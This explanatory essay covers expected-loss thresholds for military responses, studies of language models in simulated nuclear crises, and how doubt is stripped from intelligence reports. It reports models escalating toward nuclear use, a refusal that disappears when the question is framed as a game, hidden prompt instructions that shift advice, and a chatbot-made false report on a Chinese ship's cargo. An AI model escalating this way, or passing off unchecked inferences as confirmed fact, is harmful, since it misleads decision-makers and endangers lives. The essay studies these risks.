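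Ministers may well refuse to put a number on the lives of airline passengers. A tool can work without one by showing how much worse a missed attack would have to be than a wrongful shot for its recommendation to change. If the probability of an attack is 40%, firing does less expected harm than holding fire when a missed attack is more than 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful shot. A captain who can't say whether the right ratio is 3 or 5 doesn't need to, because the tool would recommend firing in both cases.

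### What waiting is worth

Suppose armed boats are gathering off a port, and the captain puts the chance that they will attack at 40%. Assign a loss of 100 to firing on boats that would not have attacked, and a loss of 300 to holding fire against boats that do attack. The expected loss is then 0.6 × 100, or 60, if he fires now, and 0.4 × 300, or 120, if he never fires. If those were his only options, he should fire.

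But he could also send a drone to watch the boats for an hour. Suppose there is a 0.41 chance that this would raise his estimate to 90% and a 0.59 chance that it would lower it to 5%. At 90% he would fire, with an expected cost of 0.1 × 100, or 10. At 5% he would hold fire, with an expected cost of 0.05 × 300, or 15. Before the drone takes off, the expected cost of deciding afterwards is

0.41 × 10 + 0.59 × 15 ≈ 13.

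Waiting therefore lowers the expected loss by about 47 compared with firing at once, and is worthwhile if the delay adds less than that. If the only danger in waiting is an attack during the hour, the captain should wait when boats that mean to attack have less than about a 42% chance of doing so in that time.

An observation is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. If the drone could move the estimate only to 35% or 45%, the captain would fire either way, and the expected loss would stay at 60. So besides reporting that an estimate is responsive to new information, a tool should show whether the next observation could move the estimate across the threshold.

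The captain can sometimes make waiting safer by giving up some position. Suppose the loss from delay would be 60, which is too much, but moving the ship further out would halve it to 30 and add a loss of 10 from the worse position. Moving and then waiting would bring a total loss of 10 + 30 + 13 = 53, compared with 60 for firing at once. A tool that compares only "fire" with "wait" would miss the best choice.

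### Responses between holding back and firing

Most commanders have several milder responses available, each with its own threshold. In this invented example, the tool calculates the expected loss from each response at a given probability and recommends the response with the lowest.

| Response | Cost if the contact is harmless | Cost if it attacks | Cheapest when the chance of attack is |
|---|---|---|---|
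| Carry on | 0 | 300 | below 2% |
| Turn away and warn by radio | 2 | 200 | 2% to 9% |
| Ready weapons and lock on targeting radar | 10 | 120 | 9% to 43% |
| Fire | 100 | 0 | above 43% |

The captain with the 8% warning should turn away and send a radio warning. The threshold for firing has also risen from 25% to 43%, although the losses from firing and from doing nothing have not changed. The milder responses prevent much of the damage and do little harm themselves, so firing would prevent less additional damage. A tool that offers only "engage" or "ignore" would recommend firing at a contact with a 30% chance of attacking, even though readying weapons would have a much lower expected loss (43 compared with 70).

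Leaders can reasonably respond to a warning they do not yet understand, because choosing a response often takes less confidence than interpreting the warning. RSIS gives the example of the Joint Sword-2024A exercises, which China held around Taiwan in May 2024, shortly after President Lai Ching-te took office. Governments had to consider their responses while the exercises could still have been a political signal, coercion, deterrence or preparation for war. A government may raise its readiness or collect more intelligence while it is still unsure.

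### Precautions that the other side can see

The table treats the chance of attack as fixed whatever the captain does, but a precaution can change the adversary's plans. Suppose the contact is a rival's fighter with a 10% chance of attacking. By the table's figures, locking on has an expected loss of 21 and turning away 21.8. But if locking on would frighten even one in twenty otherwise harmless pilots into attacking, its expected loss rises to about 26, and turning away becomes the better choice.

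RSIS suggests asking four questions before acting on a warning from AI. Can others see the response? Can it be reversed if later information changes the assessment? Does it create commitments that are hard to undo? Does it narrow future options before anyone understands the situation well enough? The table below gives rough judgements on each question for a defence minister watching 40,000 troops on an exercise near her border.

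| Response | Visible | Reversible | Committing | Narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall staff officers from leave | Hardly | Within hours | No | No |
| Fly more reconnaissance along the border | Yes | At once | No | Slightly, if the neighbour takes it for a search for targets |
| Consult allies | Probably | Partly | Somewhat | Somewhat, if allies ask for a joint position |
| Call up reserves | Yes | Slowly and at great cost | Yes | Yes, because the economy cannot spare them for long |
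| Announce that crossing a certain river means war | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Yes |

The last two questions often matter most. In July 1914, Russia's generals told Nicholas II that mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone would disrupt any later mobilisation against Germany. Their plans had narrowed his options before the crisis began. He ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, and Germany declared war on Russia two days later.

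Visibility is harder to judge because it is sometimes the purpose of a response, since secret readiness cannot deter anyone. The minister wants the neighbour to see her reserves if it is planning an attack and looking for weakness, but not if it is afraid of being attacked. Because she does not know its intent, a tool could show how each response would turn out under each explanation of the exercise. Staff recalls and quiet intelligence work do little harm under any of the explanations, which is a good reason to start with them.

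### When delay is fatal

RSIS accepts that delay is sometimes too dangerous. On 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, the British destroyer HMS Glasgow detected the radar of approaching Argentine aircraft. Glasgow warned the fleet and fired chaff, clouds of metallic strips that confuse a missile's radar. Officers coordinating the fleet's air defence had dealt with several false alarms and doubted this one. The nearby HMS Sheffield fired no chaff, and a missile hit it, killing 20 people.

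The warning did not have to be very reliable to justify firing chaff, because little is lost if no missile comes. If wasting chaff counts as a loss of 1 and failing to fire it when a missile is coming counts as a loss of 300, firing is justified once the probability of a missile exceeds about 0.3%. The Sheffield case therefore strongly supports acting quickly on weak warnings when the response is cheap and harmless, but gives much weaker support for quickly firing missiles at unidentified aircraft.

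Leaders may also fear losing the ability to respond at all. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes how AI could speed up conventional war until governments fear they will lose before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. That could push them to launch on warning, before any missile has landed, or to delegate the decision to local commanders in advance. But the article also says leaders may not do this, because they generally want to keep control over escalation and avoid limiting their own options. It says there is too little evidence to settle the matter, and argues that much will depend on how confident states are that they could still retaliate after an attack.

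The threshold formula shows why that confidence matters. Suppose the harm from a mistaken nuclear launch is 1,000. If a country's missile submarines would survive an attack, it can retaliate later and loses little by waiting, so B might be 10. The threshold for launching on warning is then 99%. If an attack would destroy all its forces, its leaders might set B at 1,000, and the threshold would fall to 50%. In the earlier example, where two independent sensors agreed during a crisis, the chance of a real attack was about 90%. That would justify a launch under the vulnerable country's threshold but not under the other's, even though both had the same sensors. Making forces harder to destroy may therefore do more to prevent a mistaken launch than improving the warning software.

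Another argument for speed is that visible hesitation invites attack. If an adversary learns that a navy always watches for an hour before acting, it can plan an attack that takes fifty minutes. This is a good reason to vary the delay, keep it secret, and count its effect on the adversary's future behaviour among the disadvantages of waiting. It does not show that the captain should fire at these boats, since adversaries would also learn from seeing the navy shoot at fishermen.

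### Language models in simulated crises

Users can ask a language model what to do without first giving it a threshold, so researchers have tested how readily these models escalate. The best-known early experiment is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024). *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes it and repeats part of it. In the 2024 experiment, five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, each played eight invented nations over fourteen simulated days. The games began in calm, with an invasion, or with a cyberattack, and each day the nations chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, in no predictable pattern, and none de-escalated over the course of a game.

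*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks (2026)* adds that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare. It reports that Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with twelve newer models. All the models in the 2024 experiment are now obsolete, so that experiment is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is today.

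Elbaum and Panter tested whether users without technical skill could reduce escalation. They used one small model, Mistral-7B, and only the calm starting scenario. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and added short instructions to the prompt. Each row below averages ten games.

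| Change | Average escalation score |
|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 |
| Instruction to balance objectives against unwanted reactions | 4.61 |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 |

One model and one scenario are not enough to support the paper's conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. The paper also does not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a lower score might mean that a nation handled the crisis well or that it failed to defend itself.

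Their result also shows that hidden settings can be a risk. An instruction of fewer than fifty words, in a prompt of about 1,800, cut escalation by more than half without changing any facts about the crisis. Somebody who wanted aggressive advice could presumably write the opposite instruction, and an officer who saw only the model's answer would not know which instruction it had received.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's move. They then announced an intended action and chose an actual one, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

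| Model | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the game randomly replaced its chosen action with a more violent one to simulate accidents. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model used any of the eight options for making concessions or withdrawing, even when it was losing. Nuclear strikes rarely made the opponent back down (18% of the time according to the main text, 14% according to an appendix).

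GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under deadlines. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. It lost every open-ended game against the other models, but won six of its eight deadline games. If a tool behaves the same way, staff who test it on slow crises could misjudge how it will behave in a fast one. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. In some of the deadline scenarios, players were also told that the enemy was about to launch a first strike, or that losing meant the destruction of their government.

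The scoring also encouraged escalation, because the player who took the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. A model that used nuclear weapons may simply have been playing to win. For the same reason, GPT-5.2's defeats are weak evidence that restraint invites attack in real crises. Its opponents did learn that they could safely escalate against it, but the rules also rewarded them for escalating.

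### Models as advisers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models to recommend an action instead of playing a game to the end. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models answered every version of each scenario five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

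Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of these answers, but recommended threatening to use them much more often. Together, threats and use made up between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of a model's answers. Both of these models are Chinese. The rate varied more with the country receiving the advice, from 10% for the United States to 31% for North Korea, than with added sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a nuclear strike, which raised it by at most 8 percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may be reasonable, since their nuclear doctrines differ.

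The answers also varied between runs, with all five agreeing on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that the answer might change. A tool could run the question several times and show how the recommendations divide, as long as users don't mistake "four out of five runs" for an 80% chance of attack. Consistent recommendations are not necessarily cautious, however. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

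Jensen and colleagues note that their models could not ask for more information, consult allies or signal privately. These are often the best responses, as the example of the drone and the boats shows, so the benchmark cannot test whether a model would wait when it should. It also has no human answers for comparison. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier wargame about a US-China conflict, in which Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

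A model's play in a game is a doubtful predictor of its advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) found that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. When he presented the same choice as a move in an academic game, all nine models he tested answered. In the game, the models advised a nuclear-armed state whose opponent could not retaliate. He told them that the state's leaders expected to win, and launching guaranteed victory.

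In English, GPT-5.2 recommended launching in every run, including those in which its side was already winning easily. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study, and never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war in Payne's games. The tasks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. But a ministry that had read only one of the three studies would have a very different idea of GPT-5.2 depending on which one it had read.

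Small changes in the instructions also changed the recommendations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40% of runs when its side was already winning. The rate rose to 93% when Touchent told the model to write out all its analysis in English, but was 37% when he told it to use Japanese instead. Allies who use the same model in different languages could therefore get different advice about the same crisis.

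None of these studies seems to have varied uncertainty about the opponent's identity or intent while keeping everything else the same. The models always faced an identified state. Payne came closest on intent, because when an accident made an action more violent, only the player who had chosen it had the information that this was unintended. But the accidents happened at random, and he did not compare responses to them with responses to the same actions taken deliberately. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, which tested models on an ongoing war, found them less consistent about signalling and unstable leadership than about economic and material constraints. That suggests that uncertainty about intent is a weak point, but it does not show how that uncertainty affects a recommendation.

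Two games illustrate why the question matters. In a scenario that warned of an imminent nuclear attack, Claude noted that confidence in the intelligence was only "moderate with significant gaps" and began by returning its forces to their starting positions. Gemini, playing the same scenario against a different opponent, launched an all-out nuclear attack by the fourth turn. The contrast could be due to the different opponents or to chance.

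A navy could test this before it buys a tool. It could give the tool the same contact many times, changing only the stated chance of an attack from 1% to 99%, and note where the recommendation changes from watching to warning and from warning to firing. If the recommendation is the same at 5% as at 90%, the tool is not using the estimate. The navy could then repeat the test with the aircraft's owner unknown, or with a patrol aircraft due in four minutes. The results would reveal the thresholds built into the tool, and a minister could compare them with the ones she would have chosen.

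## How uncertainty is lost between the source and the decision

A tool with well-chosen thresholds will still give bad advice if the claim it starts from is much weaker than it looks. Several people and programs have usually rewritten a claim before it reaches a minister. In this invented example, one observation goes through four versions.

| Stage | Wording |
|---|---|
| Interview notes | New informant, not yet tested. His cousin saw long trucks, perhaps missile carriers, leave the depot "around Tuesday" |
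| Intelligence report | A source with indirect access reports that probable missile carriers left the depot on Tuesday |
| Daily summary | Missile carriers left the depot on Tuesday |
| Map shown to the minister | A red symbol labelled "missile unit, deployed" |

No one in this chain lied, but each writer shortened the text for a busier reader and cut what seemed least important, which was usually the doubt. The format also became more official at every stage. On the final map, the symbol for the cousin's trucks looks the same as the one for a unit that a satellite photographed an hour ago. The minister can ask how sure her staff are, but the officer who drew the map has read only the daily summary and may not know what doubts were cut.

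Language models drop qualifiers too. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models made broader claims than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The odds of an overbroad claim were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in human-written ones. Developers have since replaced those models, and intelligence reports differ from medical papers, so the results may not carry over. But an agency that uses models to summarise its reports could easily run the same comparison on its own files.

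### Three steps that are each "probable"

Doubt also disappears when analysts join several claims together. Suppose they conclude that a rival has moved armed missiles to the border. For their argument to hold, the trucks must have been missile carriers, they must have been loaded, and they must have driven to the border. If each step is 80% likely and the three are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

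0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about 51%.

An analyst who reads "probable" three times will be tempted to write "probable" again at the end, although the probability of the conclusion is close to 50%. For the conclusion to be 80% likely, each step would have to be about 93% likely. The official American scale makes the problem worse, because "likely" covers anything from 55% to 80%. A conclusion that depends on three "likely" steps can therefore have a probability anywhere from 17%, which the same scale calls "very unlikely", to 51%.

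The steps may not be independent. If one hidden fact would make all three true or all three false, the chance that all three are true is 80%, the same as for a single step. If no two steps can fail together, the three 20% chances of failure add up, and the chance that all three are true is only 40%. The analyst may not know the exact figure, but she knows it cannot exceed 80%. (The conclusion could still be true if the argument is wrong, because the missiles could have reached the border by another route.) Software can easily do this arithmetic if the earlier summaries have kept the steps separate.

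### Curveball

The informant Curveball made up a story about mobile weapons laboratories in Iraq and told it to German intelligence officers, who would not give the Americans direct access to him. They sent reports in German to a Pentagon intelligence service, which translated them and passed them to other agencies. A presidential commission found in 2005 that this service had not tried to establish whether he was telling the truth.

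According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 inquiry, only one American intelligence official met Curveball before the war. The official, a Pentagon employee on loan to the CIA, thought Curveball might have a hangover and wondered how reliable he was. In February 2003 the official read a draft of Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations and emailed his concerns to a senior colleague. The colleague replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball knew, but that "we owe somebody a sentence or two of warning". Powell's speech contained no such warning. He described Curveball as an eyewitness who had supervised one of the laboratories, and told the Security Council that he was presenting "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence".

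The commission also heard that a German official had told the head of the CIA's European division in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief said he had passed the warning on. The CIA's leaders said they did not remember hearing it.

In May 2002, the Pentagon concluded that one of the other informants who seemed to support Curveball's story was a fabricator, and issued a notice saying so. But nobody withdrew his earlier report or linked the notice to the copies of his claim already in circulation. His information reappeared that October in the agencies' main estimate of Iraq's weapons, and again in Powell's speech.

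More doubt disappeared between the secret estimate and the version that the government published the same month. The Senate committee compared the two and found that the drafters had removed "we judge" or "we assess" in many places, which turned opinions into statements of fact. They had also cut an admission that the agencies had little specific information about Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile. US Air Force intelligence disagreed with the other agencies about the purpose of Iraq's drones, and the published version left out its dissent. The committee concluded that these cuts had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public.

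Something similar happened in Britain. In March 2002 the Joint Intelligence Committee called its intelligence on Iraq's weapons "sporadic and patchy", but in September Tony Blair told Parliament that it was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". In 2004 Lord Butler's inquiry called it a serious weakness that the government's published dossier had not made clear the committee's warnings about the limits of the intelligence.

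Neither Butler nor the American commission found that officials had deliberately distorted the intelligence. But the email about a "sentence or two of warning" suggests that carelessness was only part of the problem, since its writer assumed the people in charge would not be interested. Better records would not have changed that, but they would have made it much harder for anyone to say later that he had not known.

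### The Chinese ship

Curveball's story took about three years to reach the Security Council. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false claim about a Chinese ship apparently went from a chatbot to a planned boarding much faster. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed the episode on CNN on 18 September.

An analyst in US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, the analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went out to military officials. The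 Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says the report was "formatted like any other" and that commanders treated it as accurate.

The boarding was called off shortly before it was due to start. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, an Argentine account, says officials went back to the original data and found inconsistencies in how the report identified the cargo. So the evidence against the claim had been in the original data all along, but the report gave its readers no particular reason to check it.

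This account rests on four unnamed sources who spoke to CNN. All four said that the military had moved to intercept the ship, but only two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two that aircraft were already in the air. CNN could not find out what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The Pentagon and the special operations headquarters in Hawaii did not answer its questions, and no official confirmation or denial seems to have followed. In China, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quoted an academic who warned about putting speed ahead of verification. One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is an opinion, and China might well have answered a boarding with only a furious protest.

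The press coverage shows how quickly a story can change in retelling. According to AFP's account, carried in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN did not specify where the ship was going. The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo* says the components were on their way to Iran. The headline of TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* turns them into "nuclear arms on board". The sourcing also changed. Israel National News attributes "entirely false" and "almost started a war" to the same person, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* attributes them to two people. A reader who saw all these articles might think the story had been widely confirmed, when they all go back to CNN.

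A tired analyst could have misread the manifest without AI, but she could then have explained how she reached her judgement. American rules on analysis require a report to describe the quality of its sources and show which sources support which judgements. Reviewers can enforce this because they can question the author. SC Media's *Finished intelligence without the tradecraft* argues that AI-generated text looks like a finished report but removes the person who could answer their questions. That is slightly overstated, since an analyst still sent the report. But if a commander had phoned to ask why the analyst thought the cargo was nuclear, she could have said little more than that the chatbot had concluded it was.

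### The school at Minab

The strike on the school at Minab on 28 February relied on an outdated record. The site had once belonged to an Iranian military compound, and the American target database still listed it as a military facility. By the time of the attack, walls separated it from the compound, and it had its own entrances and a playground.

An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the building in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool with no link to the target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. The database was designed in the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years behind schedule.

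According to the New Indian Express, which drew on Bloomberg's reporting, planners had only days to assess more than 1,000 targets when negotiations with Iran collapsed. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the site, and confidence that it was military stayed high. Because they all relied on the same record, each new approval added very little evidence. The paper also reports that Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and that nobody from the team looked at Minab.

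A display that read "military site, high confidence" would have described the reviewers' opinion correctly, but the age of the evidence would have been more useful, since the New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old. If 1% of listed sites change their use each year, about 7% of the records will be wrong after seven years, or roughly 70 in a list of 1,000 targets. The true rate may be much lower for working military bases, but a tool could estimate it from past corrections and lower its stated probability as each record ages.

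The military was using Maven, Palantir's targeting system, to process intelligence and rank targets, but the public reporting does not show that software chose the school on its own. According to Bloomberg, Pentagon investigators listed over-reliance on AI as one of the causes, and some personnel had expected Maven to detect inconsistent or outdated intelligence. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Both accounts could be true if the staff thought the software was checking the records and Palantir thought the staff were, in which case nobody was checking them. Bloomberg reports that Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target.

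Counts of the dead differ as well. PressTV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from Iranian state media, reports 168 dead. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites the local prosecutor's final count of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. The news organisation Drop Site, whose reporters interviewed parents and rescuers, also put the toll at 156 or more, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children.

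The Pentagon has not yet published its findings. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in mid-October that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, and that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to withhold the report until after the elections on 3 November. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. Until the report appears, everything known about the causes comes from leaks, and the leakers may have reasons to blame the database, the software or one another.

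### What should travel with a claim

In each of these cases, a fact that could have changed the decision did not reach the people making it. The table shows what was missing and what a report on the Chinese ship might have contained. The entries in the last column are invented.

| Item | Where its absence did harm | Possible entry for the ship |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Few readers of the Iraq estimate could tell how much depended on one informant | The ship's manifest and two intercepted messages |
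| Age of the observation | Minab's imagery was about seven years old | Manifest 11 days old |
| Transformations | Curveball's account went through two intelligence services and a translation | A chatbot read the manifest; AI formatted this report |
| Inference by a model | The ship report looked like an analyst's own finding | A chatbot inferred "nuclear components"; nobody has checked |
| Dissent | The published Iraq paper omitted the Air Force's view | A customs specialist thinks these are pump parts |
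| What would overturn it | A recent picture of the playground at Minab | Part numbers that match a civilian catalogue |

The age of information has to be counted from the date of the observation. The information in a target list printed in February 2026 from a picture taken in 2019 is seven years old.

Corrections also have to reach every document that relies on the corrected source. If the October 2002 estimate had contained a live link to the discredited informant's report instead of a copied sentence, the May 2002 notice could have triggered a warning beside every claim that relied on him. Engineers already have ways to do this. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a standard for recording where data came from, what was done to it and who or what did it. Software can fill in the age and the transformations automatically, but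 somebody has to be willing to write down the dissent.

### The Admiralty code

Intelligence services have been recording their doubts about reports since the Second World War, when British naval intelligence developed what is now called the Admiralty code. The code uses a letter to grade the source and a number to grade the information. NATO forces still use a version of it.

| Source | Information |
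|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The cousin's trucks might be rated F3. The code is only two characters long, so even a hurried clerk can copy it. It also rates the reliability of the source separately from the credibility of the report. People often confuse the two, but a habitual liar can tell the truth (E1) and an honest informant can pass on a rumour (A5).

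People have trouble rating a source's reliability (the letter) separately from the information's credibility (the number). American army researchers found in the 1960s that reports with better letters usually got better numbers too. Michael Samet's *Quantitative Interpretation of Two Qualitative Scales Used to Rate Military Intelligence* (1975) found that officers differed considerably over what the same grade meant, and that the number influenced them more than the letter.

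The more recent *Meta-Informational Cue Inconsistency and Judgment of Information Accuracy* (David Mandel, Daniel Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results from two experiments with 52 professional analysts in all. The analysts saw each combination of letter and number and judged how likely the information was to be accurate. The further apart the two grades were, the less the analysts agreed with one another, and the less consistent each analyst was when rating the same combination again. The code therefore works worst for reports like A5, where having separate grades matters most.

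The letter also depends on the source's history. Curveball had none that the Americans could check, while a double agent can earn an A with years of true but harmless reports. The code was also not designed to show how old an observation is or whether a machine interpreted it. A tool could keep the two separate questions but replace the vague words with a record, such as "14 of this source's 20 checked reports proved right". For a new informant, it would have to show "none checked".

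### Readers in a hurry

Every extra line takes attention to read. The Washington Post reported in 2004, citing congressional aides, that no more than six senators had read beyond the five-page summary of the Iraq estimate before they voted on the war, though they had days to do so. A captain with a minute left will not read a table with six rows, and if he tried, the caveats could delay him more than they helped.

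A standard warning on every report that AI helped write the text and may have made mistakes cannot help anyone decide which report to doubt. It is quick to read, but officers will soon stop noticing it. Putting all the caveats behind a link is not much better, since a link to the official probability scale barely helped readers.

A tool can instead choose which doubt to put beside the claim by testing how much each one could affect the decision. Suppose a report gives a 60% chance that a ship is carrying weapons parts, and commanders have decided to board if the chance is above 50%. If the manifest turned out to be a week older than stated, the figure might fall to 58%, and they would still board. If the chatbot had misread the manifest, the figure might fall to 1%, far below the threshold. The possible misreading therefore belongs on the front of the report, and the commander's staff can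 look up the doubt about the manifest's age.

Secrecy is harder to get round, because a precise description of a source could get somebody killed, so agencies keep their descriptions vague. In September 2002 British intelligence received a report from a new source about Iraq's production of chemical weapons. The service thought the report too sensitive to show to the Defence Ministry's specialists, who might have challenged it. It withdrew the report in July 2003, after the invasion. An agency can reduce this problem by telling readers, without naming the source, how it checked a claim, and by letting at least one specialist outside the reporting chain see the original.

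The ship report needed only a simple warning, such as "A chatbot identified this cargo; nobody has checked the manifest." That takes about three seconds to read and reveals no secret source. The commanders found time for a closer look after the aircraft were in the air, so they presumably had time for one before takeoff.
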